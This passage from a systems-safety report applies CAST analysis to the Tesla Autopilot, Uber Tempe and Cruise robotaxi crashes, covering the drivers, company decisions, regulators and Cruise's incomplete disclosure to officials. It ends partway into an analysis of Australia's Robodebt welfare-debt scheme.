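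Applied strictly, that would have taken every Level 2 system off the road until somebody produced the evidence. This may be right for a system that works on any road with lane markings. For a system confined to motorways, a regulator could reasonably accept less, such as measurements of how long drivers look away with each type of monitor and a maximum time the manufacturer has to meet.

### How the driver's mental model forms

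Drivers learn what Autopilot can do mainly by using it, and it usually works. After an uneventful journey, a driver can't tell whether the car can handle a crossing truck or has never encountered one. CIEHF describes the resulting paradox that the more reliable automation becomes, the less reason a person has to keep watching it. The NTSB notes that people are poor at passive monitoring, so even a careful driver who understands Autopilot's limits may become inattentive.

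The product's name may add to the problem. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, wrote in a statement attached to the Williston report that airline pilots know how much work remains for them when an autopilot is on, but that members of the public may conclude from the name that they need not pay attention. He also doubted that many owners read the manual, and pointed out that the road at Williston was arguably a "highway" anyway. CIEHF also points to online videos of drivers misusing Autopilot for entertainment, and to a 2020 Munich court ruling against Tesla's product names.

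None of this establishes what either driver believed, since both died. The NTSB inferred from the Williston driver's use of Autopilot that he relied on it too much and poorly understood its limits, but could not determine why he was inattentive. *Pure PCM of the Tesla Crash* reaches a similar view using the perceptual cycle model, in which expectations guide what people look for and what they find updates their expectations. It attributes the crash to a mismatch between what the driver expected of the system and what it could do, and proposes replacing "driver error" with "designer error". The explanation is plausible, but the new label still assigns the error to someone without explaining why it happened. A CAST analyst would also ask why the design seemed adequate to the people who approved it.

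The Mountain View crash is harder to explain by the driver's ignorance. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that Autopilot had steered left towards the same area days earlier and the driver had corrected it. He told relatives that this had happened there several times. Yet a strategy game was active on his phone during the commute.

According to CIEHF, the absence of a collision reinforced the driver's trust in the system. Alternatively, he may have understood the fault well but overestimated his ability to catch it, because he always had before. The difference affects the remedy. Better information about Autopilot's limits would help a driver who did not know about them, but this driver had already found one himself. He needed help to keep his eyes on the road at that exit, or a car that would not drive itself past it.

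The driver's corrections could also have given Tesla feedback. The car recorded steering angle and the state of the automation, and Tesla's cars periodically send such data to the company. An analyst would ask whether anyone at Tesla looked for places where drivers repeatedly had to pull the car back. If nobody did, Tesla was overlooking near misses that its cars were recording.

For more help with such questions, an analyst can borrow from STPA. France's *Engineering for humans* extends that method with guidance on why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate to a person working with automation. France used it to compare automated parking at four levels of automation. Nobody seems to have tried the extension on an Autopilot crash.

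### The road and the regulator

The highway agency belongs in the analysis of only one of the two crashes. It had fulfilled its responsibilities at Williston, where the available sight distance was 1,132 feet, more than the 842 feet recommended for that type of road and turn, and the junction met none of the criteria for a traffic signal.

At Mountain View, the broken attenuator probably made the injuries worse, though it did not cause the car to leave its lane. *Tesla crash* (Wagman, 2020) reports that the NTSB had already found systemic problems in how California's Department of Transportation repaired safety hardware. The NTSB also faulted the California Highway Patrol for not reporting the damage. These flaws are separate, because even if damage were reliably reported, drivers would still be exposed if the repair took weeks. An analyst who looked only at the automation would miss both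 flaws, and the next driver to hit the same spot would be no better protected, with or without Autopilot.

NHTSA investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the case in January 2017, having found no defects in design or performance and no incidents in which the systems "did not perform as designed". The thrust reversers in the Learjet case also performed as designed. A regulator that defines a defect as a failure to perform as designed will not find one when the design itself permits the hazard.

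NHTSA also lacked feedback. Only Tesla could retrieve and interpret the data from the Williston car, so the NTSB had to rely on the company whose product it was investigating. Nobody outside the manufacturers knew how many miles people drove with automation on, so nobody outside them could calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's policy on automated vehicles concentrated on Levels 3 to 5, where the machine monitors the road. It set no performance guidance specifically for Level 2 systems, where a person was supposed to do the monitoring.

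This was a gap in the control structure. Tesla and NHTSA could say the driver was responsible for noticing the truck, and the driver, if he trusted the product, could say Tesla was.

### The NTSB's probable causes compared

The NTSB attributed the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system outside Tesla's guidance. It attributed the Mountain View crash to Autopilot's limitations and the driver's failure to respond due to distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

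A CAST analysis of the same facts would include all of this but wouldn't rank it. It would also add the truck driver to the control structure. He refused to be interviewed, so his reasons for turning are unknown. He had used marijuana, but the NTSB couldn't determine whether it had impaired him. Eleven of his 18 roadside inspections had found breaches of the rules on working hours, which makes the trucking regulator a possible controller too. But the NTSB found no evidence that he was tired, so an analyst would need a reason beyond his inspection record to pursue that line.

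The NTSB's recommendations are closer to CAST than its findings of probable cause are. Its probable cause for the Williston crash begins with the two drivers, but none of its seven new recommendations were addressed to drivers. It asked six manufacturers to restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of sensing whether drivers are paying attention. It asked NHTSA to verify the restrictions and to collect crash and mileage data. After the Mountain View crash, it issued nine more recommendations and repeated seven earlier ones, according to ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations*. It also widened the control structure to include phone makers by calling on Apple and others to do more to keep drivers' attention on the road, according to *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*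 (Beene and Levin, 2020).

CIEHF objects to "distraction" as a cause because the word implies that something interrupted the main task of driving, whereas a person using Autopilot may have deliberately made something else the main task. CIEHF prefers "inattention", which is more accurate but doesn't explain the behaviour any better. Its stronger objection is to the NTSB's conclusion that the driver's familiarity with the car was not a factor. He knew how to operate Autopilot, but he may also have learned to look away through repeated use. Investigators using a checklist that covers only whether the driver was familiar with the vehicle would record this familiarity as a strength.

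So CAST adds few facts to these two investigations. It would mainly lead analysts to examine decisions inside Tesla and NHTSA as persistently as investigators examined the drivers. They would need evidence beyond the car's logs to learn why Tesla left the choice of road to the driver when the software had road data, and what its engineers expected drivers to do between alerts.

### Recalls and investigations up to 2026

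The September 2016 update shortened the alert intervals, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. By 2020, the NTSB was warning of insufficient federal oversight of partial automation (CollisionWeek, *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems*, 2020). In 2021, NHTSA closed part of the feedback gap by requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, but it did not require them to report the miles driven.

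The largest change came in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. Unlike in 2017, the regulator treated a design that let drivers stop supervising as a safety defect. Tesla's remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers who used the steering function away from limited-access roads, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

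The update still let drivers use the function on roads with crossing traffic. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had received it. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The recall strengthened the alerts, but the main constraint the NTSB had asked for in 2017 still depended on the driver.

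Tesla's newer product has the same division of labour. The company first called it Full Self-Driving, then added "(Supervised)" after complaints that the name was misleading. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA has escalated an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The investigation began with crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. The technology has changed since 2016, but the control problem is much the same. The system reaches the limit of what it can detect, and the driver who is supposed to compensate gets no warning.

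A separate NHTSA investigation covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. Over the past decade, the agency has opened 46 special investigations into crashes involving Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology, and more than a dozen of those crashes killed someone. Without mileage data from comparable roads, these counts can't show whether the systems are more dangerous than ordinary driving.

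In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software did not cause the crash. A CAST analyst would still want to know why he pressed the pedal and whether he understood that doing so put him in control. Investigators can ask him because he survived, unlike the drivers in the Williston and Mountain View crashes. He may have made an ordinary pedal error that could have happened in any car.

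## Robotaxi and test-vehicle crashes at Uber and Cruise

Uber and Cruise each wrote the software, owned the cars and decided who, if anyone, would sit behind the wheel, whereas Tesla's drivers supervised their own cars. So when a company-run car hurts someone, the analyst soon has to examine the company's staffing, its testing rules and what it told its regulators.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

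*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) compares eight methods, including CAST, which it applies to the Tempe crash. The analyses below are separate illustrations. The Tempe analysis uses the Safety Board's findings, and the San Francisco analysis uses two reports that Cruise commissioned and an outside engineer's reading of them.

### What the Uber car recorded

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system, which sensed the road with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder). Investigators could read part of its process model from its recorded list of objects. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the record for the last few seconds:

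| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
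| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
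| 0.02 | 39 | – | The test driver turns the wheel |

The car detected Herzberg early and continued to detect her, but its software lost track of her movement. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. An object with no past positions had no measurable speed, so the software treated it as standing still.

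A second rule applied when an object kept the same label long enough to build up some history. The software gave each vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could still predict that a pedestrian would cross if the software kept labelling her "pedestrian" and measured her speed. It never gave Herzberg that label. For more than four seconds, its process model contained an object in the road ahead that was either parked or driving north, never one crossing from left to right.

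Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay was also meant to give the test driver time to take over, but no sound or light alerted her when it began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

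The much-discussed one-second delay was a poor rule, but a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing it alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. Deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² limit, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. Braking within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the same calculation gives an impact speed in the low 20s mph.

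The larger opportunity to avoid the collision came earlier. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But in independent track tests at Thatcham Research in Britain, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot.

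### The test driver

The driver was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. Her phone's records showed that it was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road.

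She knew that Uber banned phones, but her experience on the job may help explain what she did. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. On her first lap that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and there was no sign that anyone had ever watched the video from the camera facing her. All the feedback she got, from her driving and from her employer, indicated that her way of working was fine.

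The operator's account doesn't show what she believed. She told investigators that her phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. An analyst would have to mark much of her mental model as "not established" and look at what her managers could have known.

### Uber's managers

Four decisions at Uber left the driver as almost the only protection against a collision. This table lists the reasons Uber gave investigators, and its last column is an inference from the Safety Board's findings.

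| Decision | Reason at the time | What the decision relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back hard braking for one second | Too many false alarms | A driver ready to take over without a warning |
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | Uber's own software, or the driver |
| Cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made it easier to log events, and Uber could run more cars | One person staying alert alone |
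| Check the video of drivers mostly after someone reported a problem | Not established | Colleagues who would see and report phone use |

Each of the first three arrangements has a sensible engineering or business reason. But as the last column shows, one group of people relied on a driver whom another group was making less reliable. The single-driver decision also weakened the fourth arrangement. Once drivers worked alone, they had no colleague in the car to notice phone use, so fewer reports would reach the supervisors and trigger a check. Even so, Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Finding that many through checks that Uber itself called infrequent was a sign that the problem went beyond a few individuals.

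Uber had also failed to share knowledge about pedestrians internally. It trained its drivers to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and several drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Drivers could use the tablet to report odd behaviour by the software. Yet the people who wrote the software's goals for pedestrians had not allowed for such crossings. An analyst with access to Uber would look for those drivers' reports and find out who read them.

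Nobody at Uber was well placed to see these things together. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no background in it. A CAST analysis would therefore recommend making one person responsible for listing what the software could not do and confirming that something else covered each gap, with the authority to keep the cars off the road until every gap was covered.

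Uber did much of this afterwards. It went back to two people per car, installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when a driver looks away, and created a safety department separate from the developers. It also removed the technical obstacle it had faced in 2017 by changing the frequency of its own radar, which solved the radar conflict, and by agreeing with Volvo which braking command would take priority.

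### Arizona, the federal regulator and the city

Arizona was responsible for keeping tests on its roads from endangering road users, but it had almost no feedback about them and no routine way to learn that they should be stopped. Less than three weeks before the crash, the governor signed an order requiring a written statement from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars had a driver, so the company did not have to submit one. The state could stop the tests, and the governor did so eight days after Herzberg's death.

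Other states asked for more. California required a permit, trained drivers and annual reports of how often the software handed back control. Pennsylvania, which wrote its guidance after the Tempe crash, asked for a second person or extra training above 25 mph. These measures don't prove that a vehicle is safe. The NTSB repeats a criticism of California's reports, that a company can improve its figures by making its software slower to hand back control. The same risk arises whenever a controlled company produces the feedback about itself and wants it to look good.

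NHTSA set standards for vehicles and left the regulation of drivers to the states. A test car doesn't fit this division, because the software and the person share the driving. NHTSA invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety, but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16 assessments, while California alone had issued 62 testing permits. Turning off Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal rule, because none required a car to have it.

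So the federal regulator, NHTSA, could assume that the states were watching the tests, and Arizona could assume that a car with a human driver needed no special oversight. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make companies' safety assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review each company's plan for dealing with inattentive drivers before allowing tests.

The city also belongs in the diagram. Herzberg stepped into the road from a wide central reservation where decorative brick, laid in an X, looked like a footpath. Signs beside it told people to use the crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The NTSB listed her crossing among the contributing factors and suggested that drugs had impaired her judgement. After the crash, Tempe replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs, which helps pedestrians there whether the cars are automated or driven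 by people.

### Macrae's study as a check

An illustration based on one official report will have the same gaps as that report. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, used 48 documents about the Tempe crash, including company papers and press interviews with staff. He coded each document for contributing factors, which he then grouped into five kinds of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

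His summary of the case adds several items to the control structure above:

- Uber could put new software on public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests.
- Test drivers and other staff had no power to halt testing over a safety concern.
- Some drivers reportedly felt under pressure to cover as many miles as possible.
- Uber had disbanded a team of specialist drivers who tried the cars in difficult situations.
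- Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California had revoked its permission to test.

The first item requires adding a controller to the analysis, the person who approved software for the road, and a constraint for that person to enforce. The last item changes the analysis of Arizona. If a company can move its tests to the state with the least oversight, each state has a reason to keep oversight light, and stricter rules in one state may only move the danger to another. That strengthens the case for a federal minimum standard.

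Macrae's account is not independent confirmation, because he relied heavily on the same investigation and some of his additions rest on journalists' sources. He also built his five categories from this one crash, so they should be expected to fit it. They are useful here as a list of places to look. The epistemic category, for instance, resembles CAST's process models, but a CAST analyst who concentrated on the car's model might have forgotten to ask what Uber's managers did not know.

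*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) applied another systems method to the same crash and put more weight on cognitive biases. Bias may well have played a part, but it is hard to act on as an explanation until someone has established what information the managers had and what they were trying to achieve.

### The first loss at Cruise: a car that moved with a person under it

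Cruise's car had no one inside. It was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off while a woman was crossing the far crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic, and the Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

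Cruise hired the engineering consultants Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash, and they found no hardware or software failure. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used the redacted findings from Exponent and those of the law firm Quinn Emanuel to reconstruct the sequence of events. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to draw the safety lessons that were outside the stated scope of both reports.

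The safety constraint is that after hitting something that may be a person, the car must stay still until someone has established that nobody is underneath. Under the car's process model, this constraint did not appear to apply. The model recorded a side impact, and the software's rule after a side impact was to clear the lane. This happened partly because the woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its lidar. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

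The car finally stopped because a wheel was spinning against her body and the software registered a problem with the car's motion. The software still had not identified a person. If it had not registered the motion problem, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Nearly five seconds before the impact, the paths the Cruise car predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but its software checked only for collisions involving the Cruise car itself. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. In both the Uber and Cruise crashes, the most important information was in the record of the last few seconds. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past movement when it changed her label, and Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian when another car knocked her off her expected path.

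Cruise said that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but thought that a human could not have reacted so fast. Koopman objects that the car keeps being presented as a robot with superhuman reactions when that helps the company, and compared to an ordinary driver when it doesn't. He also notes that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

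Cruise's taxis had repeatedly stalled in traffic and got in the way of fire engines, and the city had complained loudly. Koopman suspects that this pressure favoured designing the car to clear the road by itself, even after a collision. If he is right, the city had been enforcing one constraint, keeping the streets clear, and no one was responsible for checking how this affected another constraint. His evidence is circumstantial, and interviews with the designers would be needed to confirm his suspicion.

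Cruise contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One later described seeing the pedestrian land on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". They had good feedback and could have helped, but the car had started to pull over without their input.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes that the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after such a crash, or that a safety driver stay on board while the technology is immature. A safety driver would probably have been more dependable at preventing the dragging than the first impact. Noticing that the car has just run someone over takes much less vigilance than watching an empty road for long periods, which is the task the Tempe driver failed at.

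The first remedy is cheaper, but it also needs care. Remote staff must be able to see the ground around and beneath the car, otherwise Cruise would have replaced one controller that has a wrong picture of the situation with another. The car must also stay put by default if the connection fails.

### The second loss: regulators with an incomplete account

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had issued Cruise's permit to run driverless cars and could revoke it. For this loss, the hazard is that a regulator doesn't know how a car injured someone when it decides whether the company's cars may stay on the road. The constraint is that the company must tell its regulators every known fact about how its car caused harm, and make sure they understand.

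Cruise (2024) filed Quinn Emanuel's findings with another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers had examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. Their timeline, with some details from Koopman, shows where knowledge of the dragging was and where it stopped:

| Time | Who had the information | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
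| 9.29 p.m., 2 October | Remote assistance contractors | Cruise's first severity rating, based on their description, was a minor collision |
| 9.32 p.m. | The remote centre received a 14-second video | It ended before the dragging, and executives used it to answer the press |
| After 10 p.m. | A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood | On instructions, he brought his phone in instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel |
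| 2.14 a.m., 3 October | The full 45-second video was ready | Cruise's system notified nobody until 6.28 a.m. |
| 3.45 a.m. | A director told colleagues in the crisis channel | By morning, more than 100 employees knew |
| Later that day | Staff who briefed the DMV, NHTSA and the mayor's office | They played or tried to play the full video, and did not mention the dragging |

Up to 3.45 a.m., feedback inside Cruise was slow. The contractors who saw the most were outside the main chain of communication, and the video system sent no alert that the most important file was ready until it had all of the car's data. Cruise had a written plan for such emergencies, but one employee said that staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive".

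Cruise's conduct after that is harder to excuse. Staff knew about the dragging but went into the meetings intending to play the video without describing it, assuming that officials would ask about anything they noticed. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Police, fire and transport officials in San Francisco did see the full video that day and discussed the dragging with Cruise. NHTSA received a copy within hours, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to the agency on the first and tenth days. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

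Cruise's leadership settled on its message before it knew all the facts. Early news reports wrongly blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Leadership made correcting those reports its goal for the night, and kept that goal after it learned the new fact. Cruise's statements about the Nissan were true but left regulators with a false picture of Cruise's own car.

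Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. That finding deserves some caution because Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients, and the firm did not interview any regulators and could not determine conclusively which video the DMV saw. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. He also notes that Cruise attributed the incomplete first-day report to a paralegal with little supervision, although its deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft with the same omission.

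Intent matters a great deal for punishment but less for the control structure, because a regulator that depends on one company for its facts can be misled by confusion as well as by concealment. A CAST analyst would recommend that a named person at the company send the regulator the complete video and a written statement of every movement the car made after the first contact, and have the regulator confirm the main facts. That person should come from the safety staff, since the communications and government affairs teams had a different goal.

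The two losses are connected, because if the DMV did not know that the car had moved, it had no reason to question the rule that made it move. Cruise did not take its fleet off the road, and its chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare event. Driverless cars with the same rule therefore kept operating in San Francisco until the DMV suspended the permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Uber, by contrast, had halted all its road tests the day after Herzberg died. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24 per cent. Koopman thinks the handling of the disclosure did more than the crash to close the service down.

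### Police, firefighters and remote staff in the control structure

Several of the people who affected what happened in San Francisco would be missing from a diagram with only the car, the company and its regulators. A bystander called the emergency services. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called them, although the remote staff knew that the car had hit someone. Firefighters and police had to use the car's communication link to ask the remote centre to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

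During those minutes, the remote staff controlled a heavy vehicle that was on top of an injured person, while responders tried to direct them. The responsibilities of both groups should have been explicit. Remote staff need a duty to call for help immediately after any possible injury, and responders need a quick, reliable way to immobilise a driverless car.

The police also had a control action available, which was to impound the car. They instead let Cruise take it back to the company's premises, with officers following, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. The officers had no obvious way to know that a longer recording existed, and the deal gave Cruise first access to it. A standing rule that police receive the complete recording before releasing a vehicle would remove the need to bargain and give regulators a second source that does not depend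 on what the company chooses to say.

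## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt was an automated scheme that Australia's government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. It compared people's reported earnings with their tax records and demanded money that many of them did not owe. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. During roughly the same years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

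Robodebt's software used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning, and did the calculations officials had asked for. It broke a constraint set by statute, so an analyst has to examine how a government checks whether its own programmes are legal.

In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement worth at least A$1.8 billion, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022). Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. An appeal in 2024 added claims that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle the appeal.

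Nobody appears to have published a CAST or other STAMP-based analysis of Robodebt, but two groups of researchers have studied it as a system in other ways. In *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2022) used systems thinking to explain how the programme started, kept going and lost its legitimacy. In *Robodebt*, Clarke and colleagues treat the programme as a failure of people, organisations and technology together, and doubt that governments should automate decisions where people could suffer material harm without explanation or recourse. Neither study sets out which controller had to enforce which constraint, so the control structure below is an illustration based mainly on two official inquiries.

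### How averaging created false debts

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. They report all of this correctly. The tax office has a single figure for the year, A$26,000. Robodebt's software divided such figures by 26, which here gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. It would then compare A$1,000 with the zero the person had reported for those fortnights and infer that they had hidden income.

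The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Here is a simplified rule, in which the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

benefit with no earnings = 550

benefit with earnings of 1,000 = 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 100

false debt = 13 × (550 − 100) = A$5,850

Another person might really earn A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights and report nothing for 13 of them. That person does owe A$5,850, but their tax record shows the same A$26,000, so nobody could tell the two people apart from the annual total. In control terms, the feedback lacked the information needed for the decision. Better software could not have recovered it from the same data, so somebody had to look at payslips or bank statements.

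Under Robodebt, the department invited recipients to disprove the debts it had inferred and demanded repayment if they did not, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, and BTW Media notes that people might have to ask employers for old records.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, its staff compared debts based on averaging with manually calculated debts, and just over 95 per cent of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which covers the findings of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were or how many debts were too high, but it was a good reason to find out before sending demands.

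Staff had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income had been steady. Two officials who helped develop Robodebt told investigators that they saw no difference in principle between the old practice and the new one, and both inquiries accepted that the officials believed this. But under the old practice, staff had some assurance that the average was realistic. Robodebt removed that safeguard and made averaging the default for anyone who did not supply better evidence.

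### Legal rules as safety constraints

The first step of a CAST analysis could look like this:

- **Loss:** people pay money they do not owe, or suffer distress because the government demands it.
- **Hazard:** the department treats someone as a debtor without adequate evidence of what they earned in the fortnights concerned.
- **Safety constraint:** the department must not raise a debt unless the evidence shows what the person earned in those fortnights.

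The constraint closely follows Australian social security law, which based entitlement on fortnightly income and allowed averaging only in limited circumstances. STAMP can treat a legal rule like a pressure limit because both are conditions a system has to meet. Feedback on a legal breach can be much slower, though, because a department can argue about the meaning of a statute for years before a court decides, whereas a gauge shows excess pressure within seconds.

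A government can also change the law. Officials initially told each other that the scheme would need new legislation, and they could have proceeded lawfully by asking Parliament for it. If Parliament had agreed, the person in the example would have received the same false debt, but an analyst who wrote the constraint as "the scheme must comply with the Act" would have found nothing wrong. It is safer to write the constraint in terms of the harm and use the statute as evidence of what the system was supposed to prevent.

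### The controllers

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and legislation, and the Department of Human Services (DHS) made the payments and recovered debts. In this illustration, the controlled process is DHS raising debts.

| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Feedback and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers and Cabinet's budget committee | Approve only lawful measures | Approved the scheme in March 2015 | The proposal did not mention averaging and said that the assessment of income would not change |
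| DHS | Raise only debts that the evidence supports | Designed and ran the scheme | Pressure to find savings; compliance staff who did not understand the law |
| DSS | Keep payments within the law | Objected, then dropped its objection | DHS assured it that the scheme would not use averaging |
| Government lawyers | Warn when a practice is unlawful | Warned DSS in 2014, then gave incorrect advice in 2017 | DHS did not properly involve its own lawyers in the design; someone put pressure on the DSS lawyer in 2017 |
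| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Correct wrong decisions | Ruled against individual debts | DHS did not appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Investigate poor administration | Found in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law | DSS gave an incomplete account |
| Recipients | Report their earnings and challenge errors | Had to disprove debts from years earlier | Needed old records; could not read the rulings that other people had won |

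Recipients' control action was to appeal, but each appeal could change only one debt. The people who could stop the whole scheme were at the top of the table and depended on DHS and DSS to tell them what it did.

### Where the warnings stopped

In November 2014, lawyers at DSS advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed this advice to DHS at the time. DSS did raise its objections in January 2015, while DHS was preparing a brief for the social services minister, Scott Morrison. A DHS manager responded by removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from the draft, along with the reference to new legislation.

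The version Morrison signed on 20 February again mentioned that legislation might be needed, but it did not make it clear that averaging was the reason. The proposal that reached Cabinet's budget committee on 25 March said there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

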